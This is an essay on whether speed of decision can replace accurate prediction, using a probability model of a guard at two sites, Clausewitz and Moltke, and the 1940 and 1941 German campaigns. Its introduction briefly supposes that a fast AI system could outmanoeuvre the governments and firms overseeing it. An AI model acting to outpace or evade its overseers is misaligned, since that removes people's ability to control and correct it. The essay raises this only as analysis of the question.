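# Decision speed versus foresight in adversarial competition

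## What it means for speed to substitute for foresight

Armies, companies and game players often have to act without knowing what an opponent will do next. They can predict the opponent's move and commit to a plan that fits, or they can watch what the opponent does and respond quickly enough for the response to still be useful. Most competitors do some of both. The question is how far speed can replace prediction, and in particular whether a side that predicts badly can still win by observing, deciding and acting faster than its opponent.

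Soldiers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether speed can substitute for foresight, and mathematicians and management scholars have since encountered versions of the question in their own fields. It matters for AI because software can already make some decisions far faster than people or committees, while its forecasts of how an opponent will behave may be no better than theirs. If speed makes up for poor forecasts, such a system could outmanoeuvre the governments and firms that oversee it. Otherwise, its speed is much less valuable than it seems.

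### Terms

A decision cycle is the repeated sequence of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting, and its length is the time from an event to the effect of the response. If an artillery battery spots enemy guns firing at noon and its own shells land on them at ten past, its cycle takes ten minutes, including the officer's thinking, the loading, the aiming and the flight of the shells. A cycle can be slow even when people think quickly, because many headquarters run on a fixed timetable of meetings. An article from NDU Press (2021), the publisher of the US National Defense University, described units that went into exercises with such timetables and made no allowance for how fast and how often the enemy acted.

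Tempo is how fast one side completes its cycles relative to its opponent. The U.S. Army's *The Relative Advantage of Tempo* explains that Army doctrine also defines tempo relative to the enemy. For example, a battery with a ten-minute cycle gets three tries at enemy guns that take half an hour to fire and drive off. If the guns need only five minutes, the same battery, working just as fast, always fires after they have left.

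Foresight is accurate prediction of what will happen over the period a plan covers, including how the opponent will respond. For example, a battery commander has foresight if they know today that the guns will be behind the church tomorrow morning.

To adapt is to change what one does because of how earlier actions turned out. An artillery battery adapts if its shells keep falling on empty ground and it starts shelling the road out instead. The U.S. Marine Corps' doctrinal manual *Command and Control* says feedback lets commanders adapt, and illustrates this with a fictional battle. A lieutenant has her platoon ready below a hill at 3:15, but waits because the battalion has scheduled its bombardment for 3:30. She takes the hill on time and finds no sign that the enemy was ever there. Elsewhere in the story, the larger force discards its original plan, improvises another and has nearly won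 within a day. The Marine Corps invented the battle to teach its doctrine, so it isn't evidence that adapting works. The story also complicates the lesson, because the chief of staff credits the discarded planning with making the improvisation possible.

Military writers also divide war into three levels. The tactical level is the conduct of fights, such as silencing those guns. The operational level is the conduct of campaigns, such as deciding which batteries to silence, and in what order, so the army can cross a river and reach a port. The strategic level is the choice of aims and means for the whole contest, including whether the port is worth a war.

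### Three claims about speed

People who praise speed tend to conflate three claims. The mildest is that, of two sides equal in everything else, the faster does better. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Command and Control Theory* adds that the advantage grows as decision cycles repeat. Hardly anyone disputes that speed helps, but this doesn't establish how much worse the faster side can be at other things and still keep its advantage.

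A bolder claim is that speed can make up for poor prediction. *Driving in the Dark* (Richard Danzig, 2011), an essay on how the US Department of Defense buys equipment, makes the clearest case for it. The department waits years between deciding to buy equipment and receiving it, and each month cut from that wait is a month it doesn't have to predict. Danzig granted that long procedures may improve the odds of hitting a target that stands still or moves predictably, but they leave the planner behind when the target moves unpredictably.

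One of the essay's examples is the roadside bomb, which caused between half and four-fifths of American deaths in Iraq from the summer of 2005 to the spring of 2008. The main types were apparent by 2005 at the latest, yet the Pentagon did not act on a request for blast-resistant vehicles until late 2007. A participant who defended the delay asked who could have guessed in 2003 what the bombs of 2007 would be like. Danzig replied that nobody could have, and that this was the reason to decide faster.

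Defence against biological attack is another example. Detection systems of the time looked for a short list of known pathogens, so they relied on predicting what an attacker would use, even though an attacker can modify a pathogen or make a new one. A programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, worked instead on making vaccine quickly. According to Danzig, it had shown that it could produce a million units against a previously unknown virus within 16 weeks. This speed removes the need to predict the specific virus, but someone must still make the coarser prediction, well in advance, that fast vaccine production will be worth paying for. Danzig also advised continuing to improve forecasts while planning for them to fail, and delaying some choices until late in a programme, when more is known.

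The boldest claim is that speed alone can win the whole contest. The military historian James Lacey (2026) comes close to it in *Humanity's Last Order*, writing that any military that keeps humans "in the loop", or even "on the loop", will lose. The first phrase usually means that a person approves each action, and the second that a person watches and can step in. But Lacey's prediction depends on machines that match or beat people at every cognitive task, so it cannot show what speed would do without good judgement.

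The US Department of War (2026) says more bluntly, in a memorandum on its AI strategy, that "speed wins". It orders officials to manage cycle time and adoption rates as "decisive variables", and judges the risks of moving too slowly to be greater than those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. Many of these cycles are for buying and installing software. New AI models, for instance, are to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release. Doing this quickly may well help, but the argument that it is decisive rests on the claim that military AI will be a race, which already assumes that speed decides the outcome.

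Part of the confusion comes from the word "decisive". The U.S. Marine Corps' *Creating Effective Command and Control* quotes an earlier manual's line that whoever consistently decides and acts faster gains a "tremendous, often decisive advantage". That could mean decisive in a firefight or decisive in a war. The foreword to the Corps' *Campaigning* (1990) had already warned against equating the two, stating that tactical success "does not guarantee victory in war" and that what finally counts is attaining the aims of policy.

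*Speed of Relevance and Tempo in Multi-Domain Operations* (2026), from C2COE, a NATO-affiliated centre that studies command and control, accepts that AI is bringing the time from detecting a target to striking it close to zero. But it argues that at the operational level the quality and timing of assessments matter, and compressing the decision itself "changes nothing". That seems too strong, since a good assessment can still arrive too late, but it is a useful warning against assuming that a result about gunnery also holds for campaigns. Ved Shinde's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*, published by the Lowy Institute, makes a similar point about strategy. It argues that deterrence depends on seeing a situation as the opponent sees it, which faster targeting does not provide.

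### A guard and two sites

A small model shows when speed can make up for poor prediction. An opponent has two sites, A and B, and one guard. Each night the guard moves to the other site with probability p and otherwise stays put. An attacker wants to raid the unguarded site, but its latest sighting of the guard is d days old. It needs to know how likely the guard is to be where it was last seen.

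Call the probability r(d). After one more night the sighting is right if it was right and the guard stayed, or if it was wrong and the guard moved back:

r(d+1) = r(d)(1 − p) + (1 − r(d))p

Subtracting one half from both sides turns this into

r(d+1) − ½ = (1 − 2p)(r(d) − ½)

So each night multiplies the sighting's edge over a coin toss by 1 − 2p. A same-day sighting is certain, which means the edge starts at one half, and therefore

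r(d) = (1 + (1 − 2p)^d) / 2

Communications engineers use the same mathematics for a sensor that reports to a distant receiver. Luo and Pappas (2025), in *On the Role of Age and Semantics of Information in Remote Estimation*, give the general form for any finite number of states, which is the matrix of one-step switching probabilities raised to the power d. *Variable-Length Stop-Feedback Coding for Minimum Age of Incorrect Information* (2024) uses a symmetric source, which, like the guard, is equally likely to jump to any of its other states.

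| Age of sighting | p = 0.02 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 2 days | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 3 days | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 5 days | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Suppose a rival attacker never sees the guard but knows something about the opposing commander, and names the right site on 70% of days. With p = 0.2, this forecaster does worse than an attacker with one-day-old information (right 80% of the time) and better than one with two-day-old information (68%). Five-day-old information is barely better than a coin flip. For a forecaster who is right with probability q, the break-even age is ln(2q − 1) / ln(1 − 2p), or about 1.8 days here. In the model, speed substitutes for foresight in the sense that an attacker with no insight into the commander does better than a fairly good forecaster as long as its information is fresher than the break-even age.

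With p = 0.02 the guard hardly ever moves. Five-day-old information is still right 91% of the time, and even a three-week-old sighting would beat the forecaster. Cutting the delay from five days to one adds only 7 percentage points, compared with 26 when p is 0.2. Age is a poor measure of how accurate information is in such cases. *Age of Incorrect Information for Pull-Based State Estimation of General Markov Sources* (2026) makes the general point that an old update may still be accurate if nothing has changed, while a recent one may already be wrong.

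With p = 0.5, the guard in effect tosses a coin every night, so neither yesterday's sighting nor a forecast based on the guard's past movements helps. Cutting the delay from five days to one makes no difference, and only a sighting from the same day would help. That cut helps most when p is about 0.17, and its benefit shrinks as p rises or falls from there. Danzig's contrast between predictable and unpredictable targets therefore needs another case, the target that changes too fast even for the quicker side.

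If the guard moves on more than half of nights, a day-old sighting is more likely to be wrong than right. If it moves on 80% of nights, the sighting is right only 20% of the time, so an attacker who knows the habit should raid the site where the guard was seen yesterday, and will succeed 80% of the time. If the guard moves every night, a sighting of any age is enough, provided the attacker knows how many days have passed. Luo and Pappas distinguish a receiver that repeats the last report from one that works out the most likely present state from the report and its age. In one of their examples, the source spends 60% of its time in one state. A report of the rarer state remains the best guess for three steps, after which the more common state is the better guess whatever the report said. In both cases, knowing how the opponent tends to behave is a modest kind of foresight that makes slow information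 more useful.

### What the model leaves out

The guard does not react to the attacker. A real opponent who loses site B three days in a row will change its habits or plant false sightings, and modeling an opponent who reacts requires different mathematics. The attacker also strikes as soon as it chooses a site, whereas in a real raid the information gets older during any delay between choosing and striking, however quick the choice was.

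In the model, each day is also a fresh start, so the harm from a wrong guess is limited to one raid. But some moves can't be undone. The Lowy Institute article describes a thought experiment by Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, in which American ships during the Cuban missile crisis fire automatically on any Soviet vessel that breaks the blockade. Such ships would react faster than any captain, but nobody could take back a mistaken shot.

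The two-site numbers are quite different if a single failed raid destroys the attacker's force. With p = 0.2 again and one-day-old sightings, the attacker is right 80% of the time and has an 11% chance of surviving ten raids. Suppose it also hires the 70% forecaster, whose errors are independent of its own. If it must raid every day, the forecaster doesn't help, because the sighting is still the better bet whenever the two disagree. If it can wait and raid only when sighting and forecast agree, it attacks on 62% of days, is right on 90% of those, and has a 36% chance of surviving ten raids.

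## Friction, uncertainty and delegated command in Prussian thought, 1832 to 1871

The attacker in the two-site model always gets a true sighting, however old, and always carries out the raid it chose. A commander in a real war can count on neither, as the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz argued in *On War*. He died in 1831, and his widow, Marie von Brühl, began publishing the unfinished manuscript the next year.

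### Friction and fog

Clausewitz borrowed the word friction from mechanics to describe the many small mishaps that make action in war harder than it looks on paper. He compared war to the journey of a traveller who expects to cover the last two stages of the day by evening, on a main road with hired horses. The next stop has no horses, or bad ones, and hills, poor roads and darkness follow, until he is glad to reach any station at all, even if he sleeps badly there. In war, rain can lengthen a battalion's march from three hours to eight and keep cavalry from charging properly because the horses sink into the ground.

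Clausewitz traced much of this friction to the fact that an army is made up of individuals, any one of whom can hold up the rest. If an attack needs twenty units to arrive on time, and each independently has a 95% chance of doing so, all twenty will be on time in only 36% of attempts. So a commander who wants to predict a battle has to predict their own army as well as the enemy's. Clausewitz granted that an iron will can crush the obstacles, but only by crushing the army along with them. The American air force colonel John Boyd later complained that Clausewitz had thought too little about how to increase the enemy's friction.

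In his chapter on intelligence in war, Clausewitz warned that many reports contradict each other, more are false and most are doubtful. Fear makes people exaggerate, and one alarming rumour seems to confirm the next. Samuels (2020), in *The "Finely-Honed Blade"*, quotes Clausewitz's conclusion that the difficulty of recognising things accurately is among the most serious sources of friction. Later writers called this uncertainty about the enemy, the situation and one's own side the "fog of war". Clausewitz's chapter on friction also describes literal fog, which hides the enemy, keeps a battery from firing at the right moment and stops a report from reaching the general.

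False reports make speed less valuable. If 30% of the sightings in the two-site model give the wrong site, and the guard moves on a fifth of nights, an attacker with day-old reports is right 62% of the time instead of 80%. This is worse than the forecaster who is right on 70% of days. Cutting the delay from five days to one raises the attacker's accuracy by 10 percentage points, compared with 26 when the reports are true. Clausewitz advised commanders to hold to a considered judgement, like a rock in the surf, and not react to each new alarm.

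### Whether Clausewitz distrusted planning

Readers often take this to mean that Clausewitz had little faith in plans. The best-known argument behind that reading is the historian Alan Beyerchen's *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity and the Unpredictability of War* (1992). As Samuels summarises Beyerchen's argument, Clausewitz saw war as a system in which small causes can have large effects and slight differences at the start can change the outcome. Clausewitz compared war to wrestling, where many of one wrestler's holds are possible only because of what the other has just done.

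Terence Holmes, another Clausewitz scholar, objected in 2007 that planning is a dominant theme of *On War* and that commentators had neglected it. On Holmes's reading, Clausewitz discussed the enemy's responses mainly to show that a plan must predict and allow for them. Holmes also took Clausewitz to mean that friction makes the plan very hard to carry out, and that the gifted commander is needed above all to overcome this difficulty.

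Part of Holmes's case concerns translation. In one passage Clausewitz used the German verb *erraten*, which means to guess correctly, rather than *raten*, which only means to guess. The standard English translation also omits a reference to planning from a sentence about steadfastness. Clausewitz wrote that steadfastness draws some of its strength from the way an activity becomes more planned the longer it lasts.

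Other passages fit Holmes's reading. *War Without Policy* (Pfitzner, 2022) quotes Clausewitz as saying that nobody in their senses starts a war without being clear about what they intend to achieve and how they intend to conduct it. Abegglen's *Is Military Genius made or born?* quotes a line saying that it takes great strength of character to carry out the plan despite thousands of diversions.

Clausewitz wrote in the second book of *On War* that the interaction between two sides by its nature works against planning. In the third, he explained that a plan rests partly on guesses, some of which will turn out wrong, and that many details cannot be settled in advance. Strategy therefore has to be directed in the field, with the army, and can "never take its hand from the work".

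Samuels reports that most later writers have sided with Beyerchen, but the text supports Holmes on the narrower question of whether Clausewitz distrusted planning. Clausewitz wanted commanders to plan and to think through the enemy's replies as they did so. Holmes, however, understates how often Clausewitz expected those replies to upset the plan. Some of the tension in the book may exist only because Clausewitz never finished revising it. Either way, the book offers little support for replacing foresight with quick reactions, since Clausewitz wanted a forecast good enough to plan on and a commander on the spot to correct it.

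### What Moltke planned and what he left open

Helmuth von Moltke, who headed the Prussian General Staff from 1857 to 1888, had to decide in practice how far ahead to plan. In his 1871 essay on strategy, he wrote that no plan can reach "with any certainty" past an army's first clash with the enemy's main force, because victory or defeat there changes the situation so much that nobody can foresee what follows. This claim is narrower than the slogan derived from it, that no plan survives contact with the enemy. The quoted words come from the translation given by WIST, a website that collects quotations.

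The slogan leaves out the words about certainty, which turns a limit on how far ahead a commander can be sure into a claim that every plan fails. It also replaces the enemy's main force with any enemy at all, although an army can drive off patrols for a week without changing its plan. Moltke wrote in the same essay that only a layman would expect a campaign to follow an idea worked out in every detail beforehand to the very end. But he also described strategy as the further development of an original guiding idea as circumstances change, which implies that part of the plan should last. And he warned that an army can hardly ever correct a mistake in how it first assembles, which was a reason to plan that stage with great care.

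The war against France in 1870 shows how much Moltke thought could be planned in advance. *The Franco-German War of 1870-71*, his history of the war, describes railway and marching tables that gave every body of troops its day and hour of departure, its meal stops and the place where it would leave the train. Once war came, the movement needed only the king's signature to begin. The king ordered mobilisation on the night of 16 July, and a fortnight later 300,000 men had assembled on the Rhine and beyond. It helped that a timetable depends mostly on one's own side, so the enemy had little chance to upset it.

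The plan became much looser beyond the frontier. The armies were to aim for Paris, push the French away from the fertile south, and attack them wherever they found them, staying close enough together to do so with superior numbers. Moltke left the rest to be worked out on the spot.

The French had fewer men and hoped to make up for it with speed, by crossing the Rhine and separating the south German armies from the north German ones. Regiments hurried to the frontier before their reservists and equipment had arrived, and the reservists crowded the railway stations because the depots often didn't know where the regiments were. Staff officers had maps of Germany but none of France. When Napoleon III reached the army eight days after declaring war and ordered it to advance, his marshals told him that it couldn't.

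Moltke was describing his own success, and according to his nephew he believed that published military history is "always dressed for effect". But if his account is even roughly right, the side that had prepared in more detail was also faster, and the French were slow because they rushed without preparing.

Near the end of his life Moltke extended his view of plans to politics. In a letter of January 1890, which the British military writer Spenser Wilkinson printed in *The Brain of an Army*, he wrote that neither the commander nor the statesman can set a goal in advance and be certain of reaching it. What a government can demand at the end of a war depends on how the battles went.

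### How delegation saves time

If no plan can extend past the first battle, commanders have to make new decisions quickly once it starts. The Prussian answer is now called mission command, in which superiors state the purpose and subordinates choose how to achieve it. In his introduction to *Moltke on the Art of War*, the historian Daniel Hughes dates two of its hallmarks to guidelines of 1858, soon after Moltke took over the General Staff. Commanders were to order as little as possible, and only what was practicable. Clausewitz had also wanted local commanders to act independently, but Moltke took the idea further.

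Delegating decisions saves time by removing trips up and down the hierarchy. Suppose a report from the front passes through four headquarters and each holds it for two hours. The report is eight hours old when the top commander decides. If each headquarters also holds the order for two hours on the way down, it reaches the front sixteen hours after the event, even if messengers take no time. An officer at the front who may decide alone, and takes two hours to do so, finishes fourteen hours sooner. To match that without delegating, each headquarters would have to cut its two hours to fifteen minutes in both directions.

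Delegation also changes whose knowledge the army uses. Samuels, drawing on work by Stephen Bungay, divides friction into three gaps: between what commanders would like to know and what they do know, between what they order and what their units do, and between what the units do and what that achieves. Initiative is worth more, and exact obedience less, when war is hard to predict and the officer on the spot sees more than headquarters. Detailed orders make more sense if headquarters has the better view and can predict the results. The decision to delegate therefore rests partly on a judgment about who has the best information, which an army could get wrong.

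Delegated command also takes years of preparation. Officers who have trained together can guess what their neighbours will do without asking, which is a kind of foresight about one's own side. Moltke gained substantial control over staff rides, in which officers worked through military problems on the ground, and the General Staff's influence later spread to large manoeuvres. Subordinates must also understand the purpose well enough to act on it in unforeseen situations. Superiors must tolerate honest mistakes, since officers who expect punishment for a failed initiative will wait for orders, which brings back the sixteen-hour delay.

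The main drawback of delegated command is weaker coordination. At Wörth in Alsace, on 6 August 1870, the Crown Prince of Prussia sent orders not to bring on a battle that day. General von Kirchbach's corps was already so deep in the fighting that he continued on his own responsibility. The Bavarians on his right obeyed an order to break off, which deprived him of the flank attack he needed. They later came back and the Germans won, losing more than 10,000 men. But headquarters had not meant to fight, so its cavalry was still in the rear. According to Moltke, it arrived at nine in the evening, too late to pursue.

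### Spicheren, 6 August 1870

On the same day, farther north-west, another subordinate started an unplanned battle. General von Steinmetz had moved the First Army across the Second Army's line of march, and Moltke attributed the move to a shortage of room in the villages to the north. Units from both armies were therefore converging on Saarbrücken. General von Kameke's division arrived first, towards noon, and Prussian cavalry came under fire from the heights of Spicheren beyond the town. The French seemed to be retreating, so Kameke took the troops on the heights for a rearguard and attacked at once. But General Frossard had entrenched a whole corps there, and Kameke had only one brigade on the field.

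Neighbouring generals rescued him by sending whatever troops they had, and two of them had set off towards the sound of the guns before any order came. The first troops of two fresh divisions joined the fight at four o'clock. By then battalions and companies had become badly mixed up, and three generals arrived one after another and took over command. The French fell back at nightfall. The Prussians lost 4,871 men to the French 4,078 and were outnumbered all day.

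By one o'clock another Prussian division had come within about four miles of the fighting. Later, believing the battle was over, it camped as ordered at a place its corps commander had picked before anyone knew there would be a battle. Moltke thought a determined attack by this division would have decided the battle, so following orders could also do harm.

Kameke's forecast was wrong, but other Prussian generals made up for it by coming to his aid faster than the French generals came to Frossard's. Three more French corps were between nine and nineteen miles behind Frossard. Three of their divisions set out to help, but only two arrived, both after the fighting had ended. If they had marched as promptly as the Prussians, Kameke could have lost most of his division.

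Critics complained that the battle was fought in the wrong place and interfered with more important plans. Moltke replied that it had kept a French corps from withdrawing unharmed and had restored contact with the enemy's main force, and that a tactical victory almost always fits a strategic plan. This argument was easier to make because his side had won and had larger armies than the French.

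## The German campaigns of 1940 and 1941

Seventy years after Spicheren, the German army still expected officers at the front to act without waiting for orders. In May and June 1940 it beat France in six weeks. A year later much the same army, under many of the same generals, invaded the Soviet Union and won bigger battles than any in France, but failed to win the campaign. The Germans usually decided and moved faster than their opponents in both campaigns. But they predicted the enemy's behaviour well in 1940 and badly in 1941, so comparing the two campaigns is a rough test of how far speed can replace foresight.

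### Ten days to the Channel

On 10 May 1940 Germany attacked the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Army Group B advanced through the Netherlands and central Belgium. The Allies expected the main attack there, and the best French and British troops moved into Belgium to meet it. Army Group A, which had more than twice as many tanks, drove through the Ardennes, wooded hills farther south, towards the river Meuse. General Heinz Guderian's corps led the advance with three panzer (armoured) divisions.

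French planners had expected such an attack to take at least two weeks to reach the Meuse, but Guderian's tanks got there in 57 hours. They took the town of Sedan, on the near bank, on 12 May. Infantry crossed the river on the afternoon of 13 May, and tanks followed the next morning. Guderian then turned two of his divisions west, and on 20 May German troops reached the Channel, cutting off the Allied armies in Belgium. The British escaped by sea from Dunkirk, and France surrendered in June.

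Guderian could order the Meuse crossing quickly because his staff had already written orders for one in a war game a month earlier. They changed the times and objectives and sent the orders out again. Guderian also used bombers instead of waiting for his heavy artillery, much of which was stuck in traffic in the Ardennes. Eight hours of bombing caused only 56 French casualties and destroyed no bunkers by direct hits, but it cut the telephone cables, which the French had mostly laid in the open.

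At about 19:00 on 13 May, a French artillery observer's report was garbled as others passed it on and became a rumour that German tanks were near the village of Bulson, south of Sedan. Most of the gunners and infantry of the French 55th Division fled, although no German tank crossed the river for another twelve hours. General Lafontaine, the division's commander, still had fresh troops for a counterattack that evening.

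| Time | German side | French side |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May, 17:50 | Guderian's corps sends a warning order of under 200 words | – |
| 12 May, 18:45 | The 1st Panzer Division sends its own warning order | – |
| 13 May, about 16:00 | Infantry start crossing the river | Reserves receive their first order to advance |
| 13 May, 19:00 | Infantry push inland | Lafontaine has two infantry regiments and two tank battalions at his disposal |
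| 14 May, 01:00 | Engineers finish a bridge | – |
| 14 May, 04:00 to 05:00 | – | Lafontaine orders the attack |
| 14 May, about 07:30 | The first tanks cross | The first column attacks |
| 14 May, 08:45 | Tanks have just reached the ridge at Bulson | Tanks reach the ridge minutes too late |
| 14 May, 10:45 | – | Lafontaine orders a retreat as his second column reaches its starting line |

Lafontaine spent much of the night inspecting the ground, trying to rally fleeing soldiers and looking for his corps commander, because he wanted an order before he attacked. Retreating troops blocked the roads. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, his training had also taught him to prepare a combined infantry and artillery response carefully, and he was reluctant to send his men in too fast.

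If Lafontaine had decided in half the time and nothing else had changed, his tanks would have reached the ridge at about 04:15, three hours before the first German tank crossed the river. A night advance would probably have been slower, but he had hours to spare. On the German side, Hermann Balck, whose regiment had led the crossing, kept his exhausted men moving after dark. He later explained that something easy today can take "rivers of blood" tomorrow.

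Larger French units were slower still. General Flavigny wanted the 3rd Armoured Division to attack on the morning of 14 May, but its commander, General Brocard, didn't think he could be ready before the 15th. They settled on the afternoon of the 14th. After more delays, Flavigny gave up on the attack and spread the tanks along a 12-mile front. On the 15th officers had to collect them again, and the attack shrank to an evening raid by one battalion. Four tank battalions stood ready to join the fighting near Sedan but received no orders, according to Chemins de mémoire, a French government website on the country's wars. Farther north, the 1st Armoured Division had put its fuel trucks at the rear of its columns. Weapons and Warfare describes how German troops under Erwin Rommel came upon two of the division's battalions while they were refuelling.

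### Methodical battle

The French army had chosen to fight slowly. Its doctrine, methodical battle, called for senior commanders to plan an action in stages and for infantry, tanks and artillery to move together from one line to the next. If the enemy broke through, the French would bring up reserves and plug the gap before trying anything more ambitious. This approach made sense because France had fewer people and less industry than Germany, and its generals did not want to waste half-trained conscripts at the start of what they expected to be a long war.

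The French army planned to fight slowly, so it had little use for radios. Small Wars Journal's *A Policy of Defeat* reports that the army spent 0.15% of its budget on communications equipment between 1923 and 1939, and relied on field telephones and couriers. General Maurice Gamelin, the commander-in-chief, had no radio at his command post. Weapons and Warfare's *The Weygand Plan* recounts that he used messengers, who often had accidents on the way.

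Methodical battle also depended on the forecast that a breakthrough would slow. Breakthroughs in the First World War had always done so as the attackers tired and outran their supplies, and Weapons and Warfare's *The Sedan sector in detail* describes French commanders who were sure that this one would too. If they had been right, nine hours would have been fast enough to prepare a counterattack.

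### The forecast behind the German plan

The Germans sent Guderian's tanks to Sedan because of a forecast, although the fighting there seems to be strong evidence for the value of tempo. John Boyd later drew on the campaign for his theory of the decision cycle.

According to Rothbrust's *The Cut of the Scythe* (1988), Hitler told the heads of the armed services in September 1939 that he wanted to attack in the west, and he had in mind a push through Belgium towards the Channel. The Allies prepared for an attack along this route. General Erich von Manstein argued for moving the main effort south to the Ardennes. His plan depended on the Allies sending their best troops into Belgium as soon as the Germans entered it. The farther those troops advanced, the harder it would be to get back before German tanks reached the coast behind them.

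The Allies advanced to meet the German attack in the north, as Manstein expected. A HistoryNet review of *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, by the German historian Karl-Heinz Frieser, compares that attack to a matador's cloak and calls the Allied advance brilliant, "for the wrong side". Shuster (2023) thinks historians have paid too little attention to the mistake of advancing. If French doctrine made troops slow on the battlefield, Gamelin needed a plan without serious weaknesses, and the one he chose set his forces up to fail.

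French forecasts of the German attack were mostly bad, though some officers made good ones. In 1938 General Prételat ran an exercise in which a German force attacked through the Ardennes. He concluded that it could reach the Meuse in 60 hours, an estimate that was off by three hours. The defenders lost so badly that officers questioned whether to publish the result. In March 1940 another report called the defences at Sedan entirely inadequate. Yet on 7 May, as Weapons and Warfare's *Neglecting the Sedan Sector* recounts, General Huntziger, whose army held Sedan, said he did not believe the Germans would ever consider attacking there. He had assigned the sector a division made up mostly of reservists over 30. One of the division's officers had spent 15 days under arrest for holding firing practice with an anti-tank gun in a quarry.

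The fighting in Belgium suggests what might have happened if the Germans had sent their main force where the Allies expected it. At Gembloux, on 15 and 16 May, German tanks attacked French troops who had come to meet them and could fight as their doctrine intended. The French won, according to The Strategy Bridge's *Were the French Really Doomed to Defeat in 1940?* German tempo was much less useful there than at Sedan. The comparison is imperfect because the French at Gembloux were also much better soldiers than those at Sedan, but that too resulted from where each side had expected the main attack.

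The Germans needed both a good forecast and speed. Manstein had predicted where the weak point would be, but it would not have stayed weak for long because Flavigny's tanks were already on their way.

### Luck and disobedience

Frieser argues in his book, first published in 1995 as the official German history of the campaign, that both armies were sound and had workable plans. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's page for *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, he thought the outcome depended on how each side carried out its plans amid friction and the fog of war, and that either side could have won.

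The crossing came close to failing. French shells destroyed 81 of the 96 rubber boats that the 10th Panzer Division had brought to the river. The division's attacks failed everywhere except where a party of 11 men under a sergeant, Walter Rubarth, got across and knocked out seven bunker positions on their own initiative. The 2nd Panzer Division could not land until troops from the neighbouring 1st had silenced the guns facing it.

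Much of the speed came from officers who ignored their superiors. General von Kleist, Guderian's immediate superior, wanted to attack farther west and to use one massive air raid instead of the all-day bombing Guderian wanted. Guderian kept to his own plan on the ground. The air force commander Bruno Loerzer bombed as Guderian had asked, and said afterwards that the official order had come too late. After the crossing, the German high command wanted the tanks to wait for the infantry, which was still marching up. Jennings (2024), in *Maneuver and Breakthrough in 1940 France*, describes how Guderian answered an order to halt by reporting his advance as a "reconnaissance in force". This went beyond mission command, because Guderian was overriding his superiors on how much risk to take. The German army as a whole had a much slower decision cycle than the corps at its front.

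Guderian was also lucky not to know that the French were gathering about 300 tanks to the south. When he turned west, he left one division and an infantry regiment to guard the crossing. Weapons and Warfare argues that he would hardly have accepted this risk if he had guessed that the tanks were there. A better-informed general might therefore have waited and given the French the time they needed. This is one of the few cases in the campaign where speed clearly made up for poor information, and it did so because Flavigny had scattered the tanks.

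The German campaign of May 1940 was less deliberate than the word "blitzkrieg" suggests. Frieser, quoted in Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940 Accident or Design*, defined blitzkrieg as the use of massed tanks and aircraft to confuse the enemy by surprise and speed, break through and encircle. That describes what happened, but Marine Corps Association's *Operational Art and Maneuver Warfare* calls it a fable that the Germans designed such a method beforehand. It criticizes writers who believe this for relying on Guderian's self-serving memoir, written eight or nine years later. Richardson, in *Fall Gelb & the German Blitzkrieg of 1940*, likewise concludes that the campaign was not a major breakthrough in the art of conducting campaigns.

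Ruppelt (2017) writes in *The Crucial Role of the Operational Artist* that Hitler and the General Staff came to regard fast armoured warfare as a solution to every future conflict. Within weeks of the French surrender, they were planning to use it against the Soviet Union.

### What the Germans expected in 1941

In July 1940, Hitler thought the Soviet campaign would last no more than five months. *Rejecting Catastrophe*, by the historian Geoffrey Megargee, recounts that Hitler's generals were more optimistic, estimating 11 to 14 weeks, including a three-week pause to rest and resupply. Franz Halder, the chief of the army's General Staff in both campaigns, expected to face about 200 enemy divisions.

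The plan was for armoured forces to break through and surround the Soviet armies before they could retreat behind the Dvina and Dnieper rivers. The Germans believed that the Soviets had no reserves to replace these armies and that the Soviet state would collapse without them. The rest of the campaign would then consist of occupying territory.

Nearly all the assumptions behind the German plan to invade the Soviet Union were wrong. German intelligence estimated the Red Army at 2 million men, but by the invasion it had over 5 million. The Germans also overestimated by 30 to 50% how many units the Soviets kept in their western districts, so even perfect encirclements near the frontier would have caught a smaller part of the army than the plan assumed. Megargee attributes the errors partly to weak intelligence work and overconfidence after the victory over France. But he thinks only racism can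 explain why officers who served one totalitarian state assumed that another would collapse after its first defeat.

Ruppelt describes German war games in December 1940 that revealed problems with distance, supply and the balance of forces. Halder neither changed the plan nor pressed the matter with Hitler. The two men had not agreed on the campaign's purpose. Hitler wanted Leningrad, Ukraine and the raw materials of the south, while Halder wanted Moscow, and each kept planning as though the other would eventually agree. In January 1941 Halder noted in his diary that the purpose of the operation was "not clear".

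### Why the victories did not add up

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, and the first weeks resembled the French campaign on a larger scale. By 1 July the Germans had killed or captured more than 400,000 Soviet soldiers in the central sector alone. On 3 July Halder wrote that it was probably no exaggeration to say the campaign had been won within 14 days. On 23 July he predicted that the army would be in Leningrad and Moscow in a month, on the Volga by early October and in the Caucasus oil region a month after that.

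On 11 August Halder wrote that the Germans had underestimated the "Russian colossus". They had expected about 200 divisions and had now counted 360. These were often badly armed and led, he noted, but "if we smash a dozen of them, the Russians simply put up another dozen". Halder edited his diary heavily after the war, so the entry may make him look more perceptive than he was. The entry fits other evidence, however, and he left the boast of 3 July in place.

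Distance was one reason the early victories did not decide the campaign. German objectives lay 1,000 to 1,500 km from the starting line. Soviet railways used a different gauge, so the Germans relied heavily on trucks. If a truck covers 200 km a day, a round trip takes two days when the front is 200 km from the depot and six days when it is 600 km away. At the longer distance, the same trucks deliver only a third as much. If 30% of them have broken down by then, deliveries fall to 23% of what they were, and a faster advance brings that drop sooner.

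The trucks did break down, and the number of working transport vehicles fell by 25 to 30% in the first month. Horses wore out faster than the army could replace them. Most of the infantry was on foot and fell behind the tanks. By late July the armies were complaining that they lacked fuel and ammunition. By 3 August the Germans had suffered 179,500 casualties, and at that rate they would soon run out of trained replacements. The generals had gathered barely enough men and supplies for the short campaign they had forecast, so even a delay of a few weeks was dangerous.

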